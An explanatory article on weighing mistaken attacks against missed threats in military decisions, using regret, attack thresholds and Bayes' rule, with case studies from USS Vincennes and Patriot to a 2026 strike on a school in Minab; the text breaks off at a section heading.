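# Autonomous decisions with high regret: how to weigh errors in military operations under uncertainty

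## What makes a military decision high-regret?

A military decision is high-regret when at least one way of getting it wrong causes serious harm that nobody can undo. The standard example is the decision to attack, which commanders often make before they know for certain what the target is. Much of military law, training and weapon design exists to manage that doubt. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, describes it using probabilities and losses. Software has sorted radar contacts for decades, and in some weapons it also selects targets, which moves part of the judgement from the commander to the people who wrote the code.

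An unidentified aircraft flying toward a warship may be about to attack, or it may be an airliner. The crew, or the software that runs the ship's air defences, has minutes to decide whether to fire.

### Two errors

The crew can be wrong in two ways. In a mistaken attack, or false positive, the crew uses force against something that was not a lawful or intended target. In a missed threat, or false negative, the crew withholds force from something that was hostile.

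| | The aircraft is hostile | The aircraft is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **The ship attacks** | Correct attack, no regret | Mistaken attack: the people aboard die for nothing |
| **The ship holds fire** | Missed threat: the aircraft may hit the ship | Correct restraint, no regret |

Regret puts a number on each cell. It is the loss from the action the crew took minus the loss from the action that would have been best in the state of the world that obtained. If L(a, s) is the loss from action a when the true state is s, then

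R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min L(a′, s),

where the minimum runs over every action a′ open to the crew. Loss and regret can come far apart. Suppose the aircraft is hostile and the ship shoots it down, but only after it has released a missile that kills twenty sailors. The loss is heavy and the regret is zero, because holding fire would have done no better. Regret also depends on the list of options. If the ship could have turned away in time, the comparison changes, and a crew that never thought of turning away will underestimate what its choice cost.

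Attacking the wrong target and missing a real threat seldom do equal harm. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a medical parallel, in which a missed illness delays treatment while a false alarm exposes a healthy patient to a dangerous treatment. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a term for mistaken attacks but not for missed threats. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department addresses missed threats indirectly, by explaining that minimising failures means cutting unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives.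 A weapon that avoided mistaken attacks by never firing would not meet this standard.

Weighing errors is more complicated when a person and a machine each assess the target. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lays out the eight possible cases for a weapon that either the operator or the software can stop. A protected object is harmed only if both mistake it for a legitimate target. When the target is legitimate, three of the four cases end without an attack, because one veto is enough. These counts don't show how often each case occurs, but they do show that a second veto means fewer mistaken attacks and more missed threats. The second veto also helps less than it seems to if the person and the machine rely on the same faulty sensor, since they will then tend to be wrong together.

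### Other things people call regret

In ordinary speech, regret is the pain of thinking that another choice would have been better. Decision theory uses the word for a quantity, which need not match the feeling. An officer who shoots down a real attacker may grieve over it for years, even though the decision-theoretic regret is zero. If a computer shoots down an airliner, it feels nothing, but the decision has enormous regret in the decision-theoretic sense.

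In research on learning algorithms, regret is cumulative. An algorithm chooses repeatedly, and its regret is the difference between the total reward it received and what it would have received by making the best single choice in every round. A good algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink toward zero, which sometimes requires trying options that look inferior in order to learn about them. That is a sensible way to choose advertisements, but a warship doesn't have a thousand rounds to average over and shouldn't attack an aircraft to learn what happens, so a guarantee about cumulative regret is of little use there.

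Cyber defenders apply the term to automated responses. *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) calls a response "low-regret" if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, whether or not the intelligence behind it is correct, and "high-regret" if it may affect them. This definition classifies an action before its outcome is known, and it considers the harm of acting wrongly but not the harm of failing to act.

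The definition of a high-regret decision at the start of this section, like Frick's, concerns what could go wrong. But it counts missed threats as well as mistaken attacks, and it is much stricter. Blocking a website that the accounts department needs would be high-regret in Frick's sense but not in this one, because an administrator can quickly unblock it.

### What makes regret large, and what makes it likely

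Irreversibility matters most. An action is irreversible if nothing the parties could feasibly do later would restore what it destroyed. Frick recommends building automated blocks so that staff can easily undo them. Operators may be able to abort a missile for some seconds after launch, but they can't undo its impact. A crew that holds fire on an approaching aircraft can still attack a minute later, so holding fire is reversible until the aircraft is close enough to use its weapons. After that, a missed threat can be as final as a mistaken attack.

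Errors are more regrettable when they do harm on a larger scale. Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, recalls in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that all 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655 died when USS Vincennes shot it down in 1988. Software can spread an error more widely than a single officer can, because a fault in a recognition program is present in every ship that runs it. Greater range and endurance also increase the risk, because a weapon that searches for longer encounters more objects that could resemble a target. Work describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a weapon that could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers, and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it, because they worried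 that the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew.

Irreversibility and scale determine how bad an error is, while lack of time mostly affects how likely it is. With another ten minutes, the crew could call the aircraft on several frequencies, check flight schedules, or send a fighter to look, but with only one minute it has to rely on what is already on the screen.

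Uncertainty about facts and, less obviously, about values can also make a decision high-regret. Better sensors can reduce only the first. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, by US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), divides a choice into four steps: list the alternatives, list the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and value every result on a common scale. In its example, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier with no losses and sinking two carriers but losing two fighters, since both total 1,000 points. If she strongly prefers one of them, her numbers are wrong, and an algorithm that uses them will make choices she would reject.

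DeWees and colleagues would give machines the first three steps, with occasional human input, and reserve the fourth for people. The steps probably can't be separated so neatly. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* points out that including or excluding a factor can embed values in a system just as weighting it can. If the machine's list of results omits how neutral governments would react to a destroyed airliner, the weights the commander sets afterwards can't account for that reaction. DeWees and colleagues also allow commanders to fix their trade-offs in advance so that systems can run at machine speed. In that case, a human has judged the value of the target without having seen the situation.

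### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Nobody can compute regret until they know what the aircraft was, and the crew has to act before then. The regret in a single case is therefore a poor measure of how well the crew decided.

A military decision is better judged by its expected regret than by the regret that follows from its outcome. A crew that checks everything time allows, finds strong evidence of an attack, and fires may destroy an airliner. The regret is immense, but the decision may still have been right on the evidence. If another crew fires without checking anything and the target turns out to be a bomber, the decision was reckless even though the regret is zero. The expected regret of an action is the sum of its regret in each possible state multiplied by the probability of that state. The probabilities have to reflect what the crew knew or could have found out in time, so failing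 to make a radio call that would have identified the aircraft counts against the crew.

DeWees and colleagues accept that good decisions will occasionally lead to bad outcomes, but defend the method by arguing that it optimises results in the long run. They add that being "rational" in this sense guarantees neither success nor the right values. The long-run argument fits a rule that a navy installs on all its ships better than it fits one captain, who may face the choice once in a career, and it does not help the passengers. Still, the alternative is to judge captains by outcomes that depend on luck, which would reward reckless crews and punish careful ones.

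Judging by outcomes also misleads when the record is clean. If a system has carried out ten engagements with no mistaken attack, its true error rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent per engagement, at 95 per cent confidence (because 0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05). Attacks are rare enough that a weapon can look safe for years on evidence this weak.

### Which part does the machine do?

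Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: detecting an object, identifying it, choosing it as a target, and attacking it. Autonomy is easiest to describe step by step. On the warship, software might detect and track the aircraft while an officer works out what it is, or it might also classify the aircraft and rank it as a threat, leaving only the order to fire. The Department of Defense's main distinction is whether a human or the system chooses the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, uses the same distinction. A missile that steers itself to a target an operator has picked counts as semi-autonomous. A system may also be capable of more than it is permitted to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions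 Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. An operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of its manufacturer, Anduril.

A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop supervises, and can stop attacks that the machine starts. The two arrangements differ in practice when the human does nothing, perhaps because time ran out. A warship with an officer in the loop then holds fire, and any error is a missed threat, whereas with an officer on the loop it fires, and any error is a mistaken attack. American usage is looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator need only have selected a specific group of targets. Work gives the example of a dispenser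 that releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each submunition picks its own vehicle within seconds, so approving every attack would take 40 operators.

Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. For the warship, they might require a radio warning before any shot, or forbid firing on aircraft in a civil air corridor unless the aircraft attack first. Such orders settle part of the value trade-off before the ship sails, and the people who write them will not be there when the crew decides whether to fire. DeWees and colleagues expect that explicit numerical trade-offs would convey a leader's values better than even the most careful rules. They do not test this, and a plain prohibition is easier for a tired officer to remember.

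### Why commanders delegate anyway

The need for speed is a reason to automate decisions to attack, although a machine's mistaken attack is as irreversible as a person's and keeping people at every step might seem more cautious. Work traces American automation of air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and then to the fear of atomic attack from the air. Since the 1980s, the Army's Patriot system and the Navy's Aegis system have had automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. Operators can take back control quickly, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

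Speed does not improve the quality of the evidence. A program that classifies the approaching aircraft in one second has only one second of radar data. But a machine that needs only a moment to react can decide later, so the ship can spend the remaining minutes gathering information. Designers can use the speed this way or use it to shoot sooner.

Lost communications create a separate pressure towards autonomy, mainly for weapons that operate far from their crews. According to the Congressional Research Service, the expected military use of lethal autonomous weapons is in places where communications are degraded or denied. Some drones already come close to this. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Just Security reports, however, that each drone could adjust its flight path after losing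 the pilot's signal and prioritise targets with its own computer vision. Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly go further and choose its targets without an operator.

A designer has to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses its data link to the operator. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, the Department of Defense requires it to break off or ask an operator for more input. Jamming removes the second option. If the weapon always breaks off when jammed, an enemy with a jammer can cause missed threats at will, which gives the side using the weapon a strong reason to let it continue alone. A more robust data link would ease this dilemma, but Work notes that a link would have added cost and new vulnerabilities to the search weapon that the Pentagon declined to field.

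## Which errors have proved costly, and how did they happen?

The US Navy made both kinds of error in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark held its fire against an Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of the frigate's crew. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which the ship's crew had mistaken for an Iranian fighter. Naval inquiries reconstructed both events almost minute by minute, but later cases are harder to piece together. Most of the detail about the two from 2026, the loss of three American jets over Kuwait and the bombing of a school in Iran, comes from anonymous officials.

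### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

An American radar plane had reported the Iraqi jet about an hour before it attacked the frigate Stark, and the ship's own radar tracked its approach. Iraqi pilots regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and Iraq was not hostile to the United States, so the officer in charge of the control room expected this pilot to turn away as the others had. He put off a radio warning. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987) found that the jet turned towards the ship about four minutes before the first missile hit. That missile was probably already in the air by the time the crew sent a challenge.

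Stark did not fire in its own defence. Its radar did not detect either of the two Exocet missiles, and a lookout spotted the first only seconds before impact. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that can shoot down incoming missiles, was on standby, and the ship's superstructure blocked its line of fire.

In Sharp's view, the rules of engagement were not to blame, because they let the crew warn the jet and, if the pilot ignored the warning, fire before taking a hit. The problem was that the crew did not think the jet was dangerous. They were right that Iraq was not hostile to them, and Iraq apologised and explained that its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian target. But a pilot from a country that is not hostile can still attack a ship he has misidentified.

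After Stark, American commanders stressed to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be hit before they fired. The cruiser Vincennes was operating under that guidance and fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil-military airport where Iran had recently based F-14 fighters. Vincennes shot the airliner down seven minutes later. According to Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

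Fogarty's team found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor and transmitting a civil transponder code. Operators in the control room, however, were calling out that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The belief that it was an F-14 had started with a single momentary signal, probably from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had left his identification equipment set to that range while the airliner flew on. From then on, Fogarty concluded, a key member of the control-room team unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

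The crew checked whether the aircraft was civilian, but each check failed. Someone looked through the airline timetable and missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody followed this up. American ships repeatedly challenged the aircraft by radio, but mostly on a military emergency frequency that an airliner had no equipment to receive. The challenges on the civil emergency frequency described the aircraft by its position and ground speed, which Flight 655's pilots may not have recognised as theirs.

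The displays made the error easier to make and harder to notice. Aegis showed the position and course of every track on large screens, but not the altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number off a small display and compare it with an earlier reading, in the middle of a gun battle. The design deserves some of the blame if a trained crew can mistake a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. Fogarty found that the system had worked as designed, but the official review recommended letting the large screens show altitude.

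The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, was following the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He had much the same evidence, but his ship was not fighting gunboats at the time.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The computer on Vincennes displayed correct information, but the crew misread it. During the invasion of Iraq, the software in the Army's Patriot missile batteries twice misclassified friendly aircraft.

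On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were about to be hit. In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry traced the mistake to classification rules broad enough to cover many models of missile from around the world. The Tornado met these rules as it descended towards its base.

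The Tornado should have answered an electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, but its transponder had probably lost power, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the identification modes. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it had poor contact with a headquarters that might have recognised the aircraft as a British jet returning to base. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

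On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software displayed an incoming ballistic missile where there was only a fighter. According to *Army of None* by Paul Scharre (2018), a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, the launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing. A commander who saw the apparent missile ordered the crews to bring the launchers to ready, intending to prepare for an attack. But the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, so on his account nobody decided to shoot.

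The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its *Report of the Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the identification of friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that batteries shared too little of the wider air picture. It also faulted the way crews worked, because Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and operators had learned to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

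Automation bias, the habit of trusting the machine, played a part. But the battery that shot down the Tornado seems to have had little evidence against the software's classification. With no friendly signal, hardly any contact with headquarters and a minute to decide, a sceptical crew might well have fired too. It would have been better to ask whether they could safely wait, and the board's finding about the flight path suggests that waiting would have helped.

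### Tower 22 and the jets over Kuwait

Missed threats have become a more common worry because hostile drones are cheap, small and easy to confuse with friendly ones. On 28 January 2024, an Iran-backed militia's drone hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan near the Syrian border, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40.

American officials first suggested to reporters that the drone had arrived at about the time an American drone was due back, and that the defenders had mistaken it for their own. Soon afterwards, officials described an initial military assessment that the base had never detected the drone, probably because it flew too low. If the first explanation is right, the defenders misjudged a contact, but if they never detected the drone, no change to their decision rule would have helped.

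Officials also said the base had no weapons able to shoot down drones and relied on jamming instead. If the defenders could not have stopped the drone that morning, their own choice carries no regret, and the harmful decision was made by whoever had equipped the base.

Two years later, a similar failure came just before a mistaken attack. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. Army investigators found that radar had not detected the drone, according to the Associated Press story *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026). Loudspeakers had announced an all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike, and the soldiers had taken off their protective gear. The Army maintains that it did everything it could, but survivors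 disagree. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes soldiers who say that, before the war, they saw intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list.

At about seven the next morning, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

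Central Command did not specify who had fired. Early speculation centred on a ground-based system such as Patriot, but people familiar with the episode soon pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Sources who knew of the initial incident reports then told The Wall Street Journal that one pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Binnie (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026* that the claim was still uncorroborated in June.

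If that account is right, the error is puzzling. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence normally queries the other aircraft's transponder first and, if no friendly code comes back, goes to look. Under that procedure, even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a target unless it shows hostile intent. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) examined unauthenticated footage that appears to show the Kuwaiti jet within sight of an F-15E. No public evidence establishes why the pilot fired. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that he could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. He tentatively suggested that a ground controller had wrongly directed the Kuwaiti pilot, who then saw what he expected to see. Another commentator has asked whether the pilot shot down the friendly jets on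 purpose, in which case this was not an error.

Friendly fire can happen even when the target has been checked by sight. In 1994, according to TWZ, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after a visual identification, killing 26 people.

Investigators were also checking whether the American transponders worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned flight routes and whether the two sides were in contact, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a Czech summary of the Journal's reporting. Jamming and crowded radar frequencies may have disrupted communications. Iranian pilots have claimed on state television that their own low-level raid on a US base in Kuwait caused the confusion, but they have an obvious interest in taking credit.

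No public investigation report has resolved these questions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still cites only Central Command's March announcement for the three jets.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. This case least resembles that of the approaching aircraft, because the target was a building that threatened nobody and had been in the same place for years.

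Reported deaths range from 156 to 180. The lowest figure, which Minab's prosecutor announced in early April, is also the most detailed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Iranian officials had earlier claimed between 168 and 180 dead, but a journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) stressed that nobody independent had confirmed those numbers. American press accounts from March put the toll at 175 or more. Bloomberg's later count is more than 150, including at least 123 children, which is close to the prosecutor's figure.

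The evidence that the target data was outdated is strong. In March several news organisations reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found that Central Command made a targeting mistake using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) collects these reports and adds that the grounds had belonged to the neighbouring naval base until 2015. Commercial satellite images support this independently of anonymous officials. New walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it.

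*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The building therefore went into the war plan as a Revolutionary Guard facility. That detail comes from unnamed officials, unlike the satellite images.

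The claims about artificial intelligence are weaker. They concern Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff prepare and coordinate strikes. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

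According to these accounts, staff entered the school into Maven already mislabeled as a base, and it then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Nobody in the accounts alleges that Maven itself mislabeled it, and it is unclear how far the software, rather than the people using it, moved the site up the list. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* both repeat the allegation, but both rely on Bloomberg's interviews, so they are not independent sources for it.

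Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that the earlier version did not do these checks, though some staff expected it to. It doesn't show whether anyone had told those staff that it didn't.

AI may have mattered more because it sped up targeting. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had cut staff work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the site. The officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the error, but one that included a current satellite image would have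 had a good chance.

UN investigators concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, a duty under the law of war. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Their report is not binding. The Pentagon has not published its own report, which officials say has been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times, senior officials intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, while the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the report.

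### Where the errors came from

| Incident | Time to decide | Who or what decided | Main source of the error | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 (missed threat) | An hour of tracking, then about four minutes | Officer in charge of the control room | Expectation that Iraqi jets were harmless | 37 |
| Vincennes, 1988 (mistaken attack) | Under four minutes | Captain | Expectation of an attack, and displays that hid the climb | 290 |
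| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 (mistaken attack) | About one minute | Crew, following the software | Broad classification rules and failed identification | 2 |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 (mistaken attack) | Very little | Software in automatic mode, after an order to make ready | False missile track, and an order with an unintended effect | 1 |
| Tower 22, 2024 (missed threat) | Little, or none if undetected | Base defenders | Disputed: sensor or expectation | 3 |
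| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 (mistaken attack) | Not public | One fighter pilot, according to press reports | Unknown | 0 |
| Minab, 2026 (mistaken attack) | Days of planning, after years of stale data | Central Command; the person who approved it is not public | Stale data, under an order that left little time to check | 156 to 180 |

Sensors caused fewer of these errors than one might expect. Stark's radar missed the missiles, but it had tracked the jet throughout its approach. Systems aboard Vincennes had the airliner's altitude, and an American analyst had recorded the changes at Minab seven years before the strike. A better sensor would have added little in those three cases, because the right information already existed but the decision-makers did not have it in front of them or did not believe it. Tower 22 is the clearest detection failure among the seven if the second explanation is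 correct.

Expectation led Stark's crew to believe a hostile aircraft was harmless and Vincennes's crew to believe a harmless one was hostile. Which way a crew errs often seems to depend on what went wrong last. The Vincennes shootdown followed the attack on Stark. Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when the F-15Es appeared, about 21 hours after the drone hit Port Shuaiba. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, three days after a bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport. Three cases are too few to show how strong the effect is, and a recent attack can be good evidence that another is coming. But a crew that has just lost colleagues is likely to give that evidence too much weight.

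Software had a different role each time. Patriot's classifications were wrong, Aegis's data were right, and Maven apparently passed on a mistake that people had made years earlier. A general rule to trust the machine would have saved Flight 655 but not the Tornado's crew, and a general rule to distrust it would have had roughly the opposite result. A useful rule would have to specify when a crew should trust the system, which depends on how it tends to fail and how much information it has.

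The Minab strike allowed by far the most time for another check. The target was a fixed building that was not about to attack anyone, so the strike could have waited a day, though waiting would have sacrificed some of the surprise and scale of the opening attack. Stark's crew could have sent a warning several minutes earlier with almost no downside. For the Tornado, a short delay would probably have been enough, although the Patriot crew thought a delay could kill them. On Vincennes, reading the altitude twice would have been the most useful check and would have taken seconds. The F/A-18 case is different because the commander apparently thought he had not yet decided. In Kuwait, the pilot fired three missiles at three aircraft and would have had at least a moment to stop after the first shot, though the interval between shots is not public.

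If the reports from Kuwait are right, shooting down three allied jets within sight was an astonishing mistake, but everyone survived. The former Air Force pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine thought they survived because the missiles came from behind and carried small warheads. The crew that shot down the Tornado had much better reasons to fire, but two men died.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

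These incidents are a selected sample, well known because the errors did serious harm and someone investigated them. Nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly lets an airliner pass, and few people hear about it when a crew nearly fires and then stops. The false nuclear alarms of the Cold War are unusual because they left a public record even though nobody launched anything. The list also doesn't show how common mistaken attacks are relative to missed threats, because missed threats usually go unrecorded when the attacker misses or changes his mind and no harm is done.

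Inquiries are also biased, because investigators already know the outcome. Fogarty's team knew that the aircraft was an airliner, so its climbing altitude stood out on the tapes as the important clue. The crew saw the same track among dozens of others. Nobody has studied how often crews misread tracks in the same way without consequence.

The choice of denominator can change an error rate enormously. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,500. That rate understates the risk to aircraft near a battery, because many of those flights never came close to one. The same batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of the eleven targets they engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly.

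## How should a mistaken attack be weighed against a missed threat?

Even with a reliable error rate, a captain deciding whether to fire has to compare the harm of destroying an airliner with the harm of letting an attacker through, and judge how likely it is that this particular aircraft is hostile. If he can put rough numbers on these, he can use decision theory to calculate an attack threshold, the probability of hostility above which attacking has the lower expected regret.

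### Deriving the attack threshold

Write p for the probability that the aircraft is hostile, given everything the crew knows. Let A be the regret of a mistaken attack and M the regret of a missed threat. Correct decisions carry no regret, so each action can go wrong in only one way. An attack is mistaken if the aircraft is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so attacking has an expected regret of (1 − p)A. Holding fire is a mistake if the aircraft is hostile, so its expected regret is pM. Attacking is the better choice when

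(1 − p)A < pM.

Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + M), and therefore

p > A / (A + M).

The threshold for attacking is a 0.5 probability that the target is a threat if the two errors are equally bad, and a 0.9 probability if a mistaken attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat.

For the warship, suppose that A is 300 and M is 100. These illustrative figures are roughly the number of people on a large airliner and the number of sailors who might die if a missile severely damaged the ship (Stark lost 37). The threshold is then 300/400, or 0.75. If an aircraft is 60 per cent likely to be hostile, the ship should still hold its fire, because attacking has an expected regret of 120 and holding fire has one of 60. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for classification software, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected loss, even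 if another class is more probable.

A threshold of 0.75 can still permit many mistaken attacks. If a navy attacked many aircraft that were each exactly 75 per cent likely to be hostile, about one attack in four would hit a harmless aircraft. The derivation assumes that the crew must choose now. If they can safely wait and look again, waiting is a third option with its own expected regret.

### From a flag to a probability

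Suppose that one radar track in 50 in these waters is hostile (the base rate), and that the ship's sensor flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A flagged track is then about 28 per cent likely to be hostile, not 95 per cent. Out of 10,000 tracks, 200 would be hostile and 9,800 harmless, so the sensor would flag about 190 hostile tracks and 490 harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Share hostile |
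|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Tracks with one flag | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Tracks with two independent flags | 180.5 | 24.5 | 88% |

Harmless tracks are so common that 5 per cent of them outnumber nearly all the hostile ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(hostile | flag) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

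The ship should hold its fire after one flag. A second flag from an independent sensor raises the probability to about 0.88, which is above the threshold.

*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, by Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, staff at the US National Defense University, applies the same reasoning to warnings of a strategic attack. It compares the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the attack is real than if it is not, with a critical value that depends on the base rate and on the costs of acting and not acting. For the warship, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, which is far below the critical value of (0.98 × 300)/(0.02 × 100), or 147. Two independent flags are enough to justify acting, because their ratios multiply to 361.

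The base rate and the costs enter this calculation only as a product, so changing one has the same effect as changing the other by the same factor. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) make this point for classifiers in general. A captain who doubles his estimate of the odds that a track is hostile should change his behaviour as much as one who decides that missed threats are twice as bad.

The base rate is often the least reliable number in the calculation. If one track in five were hostile, as might be true in the middle of a raid, a single flag would mean a 0.83 probability that the track was hostile, and the ship should fire. With a single flag, firing is the better choice whenever the base rate is above about 14 per cent. Two captains with the same sensors and values can therefore reach opposite decisions if, for example, one takes the base rate from all aircraft in the Gulf this year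 and the other takes it from all aircraft that approached during a gun battle. Standley and colleagues combine records of wars between states since 1816 to estimate a base rate of 8.8 per cent a year for an attack on NATO. Most of those wars predate both NATO and nuclear weapons, so there is little reason to expect the figure to hold today. Standley and colleagues also assume that warning systems never miss a real attack, which would be a poor assumption for drones like the one that reached Port Shuaiba undetected.

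False alarms also accumulate. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, give an industrial example in which software inspects an item in 30 separate images. It is right about each image 95 per cent of the time, but makes at least one mistake on 79 per cent of items. By the same arithmetic, a ship that watches 30 harmless aircraft with an equally accurate sensor will probably flag at least one of them as a threat.

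### Two sensors with the same fault

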